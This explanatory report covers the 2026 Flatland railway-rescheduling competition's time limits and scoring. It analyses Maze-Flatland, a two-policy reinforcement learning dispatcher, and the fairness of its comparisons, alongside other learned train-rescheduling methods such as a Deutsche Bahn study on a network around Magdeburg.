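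A scenario may take up to 30 minutes, but the whole evaluation has to finish within five hours. That is an average of about 8.6 minutes for each of the 35 scenarios, and ten scenarios that ran for the full 30 minutes would use up all five hours. If an episode lasted 1,000 steps, the program would have about half a second per step for all its trains. The simulator's computing time probably counts toward the five hours too. In 2020, the simulator took up 70% of the winning program's eight hours in a test on the team's own server.

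The evaluation machine has four processor cores and 15 GB of memory, but no GPU, the type of chip that usually runs large neural networks. Teams could train on any hardware they had, but the finished policy had to be small enough to run without a GPU. OR methods normally run on such machines. The 2020 winners also had four cores, and their program brought all 3,256 trains on one map to their targets in under 12 minutes, including the simulation. The 2026 map's 532 trains should not by themselves be too many for such a program, although the 2020 trains had no intermediate stops or timetables to keep.

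### What the score leaves out

ECML PKDD describes the scoring as rewarding "punctuality, service compliance, and collision avoidance". All trains count equally within a scenario, so a full express counts no more than an almost empty local train. Missed connections and the number of times a program changes its plan do not affect the score, although in an operations centre every change of plan means more work for signallers, drivers and station staff.

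The programs also run without a dispatcher, so the competition tests the technical side of automated rescheduling and very little of the assisted version, in which the AI has to persuade a dispatcher. The score does not measure whether a dispatcher could understand a decision, check it in time or improve on it. A program could win by sending trains on detours that no dispatcher would accept without an explanation. The project leaves these questions to the separate evaluation with users that CORDIS describes.

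### The missing results

The organisers planned to announce the winners on 6 July 2026. The competition's page gives no ranking, and web and news searches found no scores or method descriptions for either track. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning has caught up with OR on the new task, or whether any program coped with the infrastructure failures in level 6.

Learned methods have developed since 2020. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) describes the project's own. Some methods now draw directly on OR. In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026) use solutions from global solvers, which plan for all trains together, to teach agents that see only their surroundings. On difficult Flatland cases, these agents did up to 23% better than MAMBA, the reinforcement learning method they were built on. Because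 MAMBA is also a learned method, the result does not show how close the agents came to the global solvers.

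## How well does the project's own dispatching method work?

Maze-Flatland, the project's published dispatching method, avoids almost all deadlocks in heavy traffic, largely by holding trains back. In its hardest test, about half of the 80 trains reached their targets, more than with any of the four rival methods. But the rivals probably did not include the complete program that won in 2020, so the result does not show that Maze-Flatland beats the best operations research (OR) methods.

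Alberto Castagna, Stefan Zahlner and colleagues at enliteAI, SBB and the Flatland Association published the method in May 2026 in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* and acknowledged AI4REALNET's support. The method fits the automated use case because the program makes every decision itself.

### Why a single policy learns little about departures

In Flatland, the "move forward" action both starts a train's journey and moves it along the track. Castagna and colleagues recorded the actions of a trained agent in 20 episodes in which at least 90% of the trains arrived. Fewer than 15% of the agent's forward actions started a journey.

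A single policy that handles both tasks thus gets most of its training in routing. It also rarely tries long waits. If an untrained program picks one of the five actions at random at every step, and only "move forward" releases the train, the chance that it holds the train for 30 steps is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. It will therefore almost never learn when a 30-step wait would have prevented a jam.

The two tasks also conflict. Holding a train looks like a mistake if only that train is considered, even when it helps all the others. Castagna and colleagues found that the imbalance gets worse when training starts with a few trains and gradually adds more, as earlier learned methods did. This is probably because, with fewer than ten trains, a program can usually release them all at once without causing trouble, and it learns to do so.

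### Two policies in place of one

Maze-Flatland splits the work between two policies, and each train has its own copy of both. Castagna and colleagues call the first policy "dispatching", but it controls only when a train may start, which is a small part of a dispatcher's job.

- The release policy chooses between "dispatch" and "wait". Waiting postpones the decision by one step. Once the train is on the track, this policy has no further say.
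- The routing policy then takes over. At a switch it can keep to the planned path, deviate or stop. If it deviates, the program calculates a new shortest path to the target, without regard to other trains.

The release policy receives network-wide figures, such as the number of trains, how full the map is and how much time remains, along with a forecast of conflicts. To make the forecast, the program compares the two shortest paths of the waiting train with those of every running train and records how many cells they share and how far away a clash might occur. Considering more than two paths per train made the calculation much larger and brought almost no benefit.

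In the earlier example of two trains on a single track, suppose train A has not yet departed. Its path shares ten cells with train B's, so the release policy can hold A until B has passed. But if A is already on the map, as in the example, only the routing policy can help, by stopping A at the switch.

The routing policy uses a shortened version of Flatland's tree observation. It describes the track up to the next switch in detail, and beyond that gives only distances, travel costs and whether there is a deadlock. Each train also receives the observations of the first train it would meet on its shortest path and the first it would meet on the alternative. The three sets have 53 numbers each, or 159 in total, far fewer than the standard tree. Castagna and colleagues kept the tree short because forecasts further ahead are often wrong.

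A separate controller skips decisions that make no difference. For example, it does not consult the release policy before a train's departure time or once the train can no longer reach its target before the episode ends.

### How the policies learn

Both policies learn by imitating a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator and scores them by their simulated outcomes. The current policy guides which actions it tries first. A neural network then learns to copy the planner's choices, and the improved network guides the next round of search. Several of the same researchers had already used such a planner for power grids.

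The method counts as reinforcement learning (RL), but it trains the networks to copy choices that led to good results rather than adjusting them directly to a reward. After training, the networks choose actions without the slow search.

Castagna and colleagues discard the data from trains that failed to reach their targets, so that the networks copy only successful journeys. As they describe it, this filter considers each train separately, so the networks would also copy the moves of a train that reached its target after blocking two others.

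The researchers trained the routing policy first, on increasingly difficult networks. They stopped once more than half of the trains arrived in a test with 15 trains on a 30-by-30 map, because further training brought little improvement. They then kept the routing policy fixed.

The release policy first learned to imitate a simple rule that holds any train with an immediate conflict on its path. It then continued training on scenarios with 10, 20 and 50 trains. The routing policy was fixed by then, so the release policy had to learn how much traffic a fairly modest router could handle, which may be one reason it became so cautious about releasing trains.

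### The test

The test has five levels, each with 50 randomly generated episodes:

| Level | Trains | Map | Cities | Breakdown rate per train and step | Breakdowns among all trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 30 × 30 | 2 | 1 in 540 | one every 77 steps |
| 1 | 10 | 30 × 30 | 2 | 1 in 900 | one every 90 steps |
| 2 | 20 | 30 × 30 | 3 | 1 in 1,800 | one every 90 steps |
| 3 | 50 | 30 × 35 | 3 | 1 in 4,500 | one every 90 steps |
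| 4 | 80 | 35 × 30 | 5 | 1 in 7,200 | one every 90 steps |

The last column follows from the others if every train counts at every step. It shows that the levels get harder because of traffic, while the number of breakdowns hardly changes. A breakdown lasts 20 to 50 steps, so on average fewer than one train is out of action at any time, even on the level with 80 trains. On the worst maps of the 2020 competition, each train broke down about 29 times as often. The hardest level therefore tests how a program handles congestion much more than how it recovers from disruptions, the focus of the vehicle rescheduling problem.

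Castagna and colleagues compared Maze-Flatland with four other methods:

- Greedy: every train simply takes the move that brings it closest to its target.
- Prioritised planning (PP): the one-by-one planning of An_Old_Driver, the winning team of 2020.
- Deadlock avoidance: a hand-designed rule from the Flatland Association that keeps trains on fixed paths and holds them when a deadlock threatens.
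- TreeLSTM: a reinforcement learning method from 2022 with a single policy for departures and routing.

With seven or ten trains, all methods except the greedy one did about equally well, though PP got the most trains to their targets. At these traffic levels, Maze-Flatland held back trains that the network could have handled.

The ranking of the methods changed as traffic grew. Castagna and colleagues report that Maze-Flatland nearly doubled the number of arrivals compared with the rule-based methods and single-policy RL. At 80 trains, about 40 arrived and, on average, no more than four were stuck in a deadlock. The other 36 or so either had never departed or were still under way when time ran out. The average delay was also higher than with other methods, and it rose with the number of trains.

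The release policy has no action for cancelling a train. It keeps choosing "wait" until the train has too little time left to reach its target, and the train then counts as cancelled. Some of these trains might still have arrived in a longer episode. But a real railway could not treat leaving a third of its trains at the depot as a success, even if the rest ran smoothly.

The release policy, the method's main tool for preventing deadlocks, also benefits from Flatland letting trains wait off the map, where they take up no track. If the trains it holds back occupied platforms, the policy would be less effective and might even cause some of the congestion it is supposed to prevent.

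### What each policy contributes

To find out whether both policies matter, Castagna and colleagues replaced each in turn with a greedy rule.

With the learned routing policy and greedy departures, the program performed as well as the full version with up to ten trains. In denser traffic it released too many trains, and deadlocks became about as common as with the fully greedy method. With the learned release policy and greedy routing, the program performed much like the greedy method but had fewer deadlocks because it held more trains back. The full version clearly did best in dense traffic.

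This is good evidence that a crowded network needs both sensible departures and sensible routing, but weaker evidence for the original diagnosis that two separate policies learn better than one. Testing that would require training a single policy with the same planner, the same data and similar observations. TreeLSTM, the only single learned policy in the comparison, differs from Maze-Flatland in all three.

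It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning when to release trains. Combining the learned routing policy with the simple rule from which the release policy started might prevent most of the deadlocks. So might a fixed limit on the number of trains running at once, but the published comparison includes neither method.

### How fair is the comparison?

In Flatland, trains can have different speeds, but Castagna and colleagues made all of them move one cell per step to create dense traffic and test how well each method scales. To measure the effect, they recreated ten cases with 80 trains from the earlier competition setup. At the peak, about 64 trains were in operation at once at a constant speed, compared with about 46 at mixed speeds. Slow trains lengthen the episode, so departures and arrivals spread out over more time.

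All methods were tested on the same traffic, but PP and TreeLSTM did worse than in their original publications. Castagna and colleagues attribute this to the speeds, since they say both methods were designed for mixed speeds and lighter traffic. This is plausible for TreeLSTM, because it is a learned policy and the traffic differed from what it was trained on.

It is not convincing for PP. An_Old_Driver's program got nearly all trains to their destinations in 2020, also at a single speed, and its fixed passing order ruled out deadlocks. But Castagna and colleagues observed deadlocks with PP and attribute them to its tendency to release all trains at once. Most likely, they tested the one-by-one planning without that fixed order. The shorter episodes and the newer version of Flatland may also have contributed.

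The claim to outperform OR should therefore be much narrower. In dense traffic at a constant speed, Maze-Flatland got more trains through than either a version of PP or a rule that never reroutes trains. The comparison includes no mathematical optimiser of the kind Zieger and Richta describe for German dispatchers. It also does not measure computing time, although faster computation is supposed to be the main advantage of learned methods.

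The constant speed also removes one of a dispatcher's most common problems. If all trains are equally fast, an express never catches up with a moving freight train, so nobody has to decide where it should overtake. Castagna and colleagues argue that mixed speeds make Flatland easier, and their figures support this for the timetables the simulator generates. They plan to adapt the method to mixed speeds. A useful next test would keep 64 trains in operation and vary only their speeds.

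### What the test leaves out

The trains exchange information without errors, delays or limits on distance. This matters less if a single computer in an operations centre runs all the policies, because it would already have most of the data, though a train's reported position can still be out of date. If the policies ran on board the trains, a lost message could leave two trains with conflicting information about which goes first.

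Castagna and colleagues also treat a low total delay as desirable but secondary to arrivals, and they intend to add delays and the use of the network as further goals. Dispatchers usually reschedule trains to keep them punctual. The test used versions of Flatland that did not yet have intermediate stops, so it did not cover missed stops or platform changes.

Castagna and colleagues involved no dispatchers and did not test whether a dispatcher could understand why the program had held a train for an hour, or correct it if the reason was wrong. The actions might be fairly easy to display, because "keep to the planned path", "deviate" and "hold" are closer to the way dispatchers think than "left" and "right".

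### Other learned methods

Stefan Schneider, Roets and colleagues tested a method on a real German network in *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Stefan Schneider, of DB InfraGO, is a different person from Manuel Schneider of the Flatland Association. The work is part of Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's programme for a digital railway, not AI4REALNET.

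Its simulator reproduces acceleration and braking, and the AI sets the speed of each train and the switches ahead of it. The test network around Magdeburg has 29 stations and 343 kilometres of track. Training covered 13 million steps of 20 seconds, or about eight years of simulated time, and took 72 hours on 45 processors.

In 72 scenarios with 17 to 41 trains, trains completed 94% of their journeys with all their stops. The figure was the same after a busy track in the middle of the network was closed, although the AI had not been trained specifically on that closure. The AI also rerouted trains that the closure did not affect, to make room for those it did. This is a much more direct test of rescheduling than Maze-Flatland's.

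The comparison is again weak, because Schneider and colleagues used only a greedy method as the baseline. That method chooses routes at random and never lets one train wait for another, and it completed 14% of the journeys without the closure and 16% with it. The study also measured completed journeys, not delays. Since the AI trained on parts of the same network, the test does not show whether it would work on another one. Maze-Flatland was given a new layout in every episode, but the railway was far simpler.

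The Magdeburg system calculated 42 minutes of traffic in under 30 seconds. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) compares this with more than an hour for classical methods with 35 trains. However, DB InfraGO's optimiser, ADA-PMB, takes no more than a minute. These times are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in detail.

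Bourgeat and colleagues train their agents in Flatland itself. The agents first imitate a global solver, then improve with the help of a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. This lets them practise on predictions as well as in the simulator. As in Maze-Flatland, the agents learn from a planner that they no longer need after training. Here the planner is an established solver from the start, while Maze-Flatland's search depends partly on a policy that is still learning.

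Bourgeat and colleagues' gain of up to 23% over MAMBA is their best result on difficult cases, not an average. They do not link their work to AI4REALNET, and neither they nor Castagna and colleagues compared the two methods.

### Other railway methods from the project

The project's report on CORDIS mentions hierarchical and distributed RL agents for railways and power grids, as well as agents that negotiate under a human "director", but it gives no railway results for any of them. Maze-Flatland is probably one of the hierarchical agents.

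*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, in which trains negotiate, may belong to this second line of work. Adrian Egli, Daniel Boos and Manuel Meyer co-wrote both this paper and the Maze-Flatland paper, and ZHAW lists two of the other co-authors, Manuel Renold and Julia Usher, in its AI4REALNET team. Ließner and colleagues varied the rule that prevents a train from waiting forever and found that greater fairness came with lower efficiency. They left out timetables and real signalling.

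Negotiated reservations and Maze-Flatland's release policy both run in Flatland, but no published test compares them on the same scenarios. A comparison would be valuable because negotiated reservations deal with conflicts between trains already on the track, which the release policy cannot influence.
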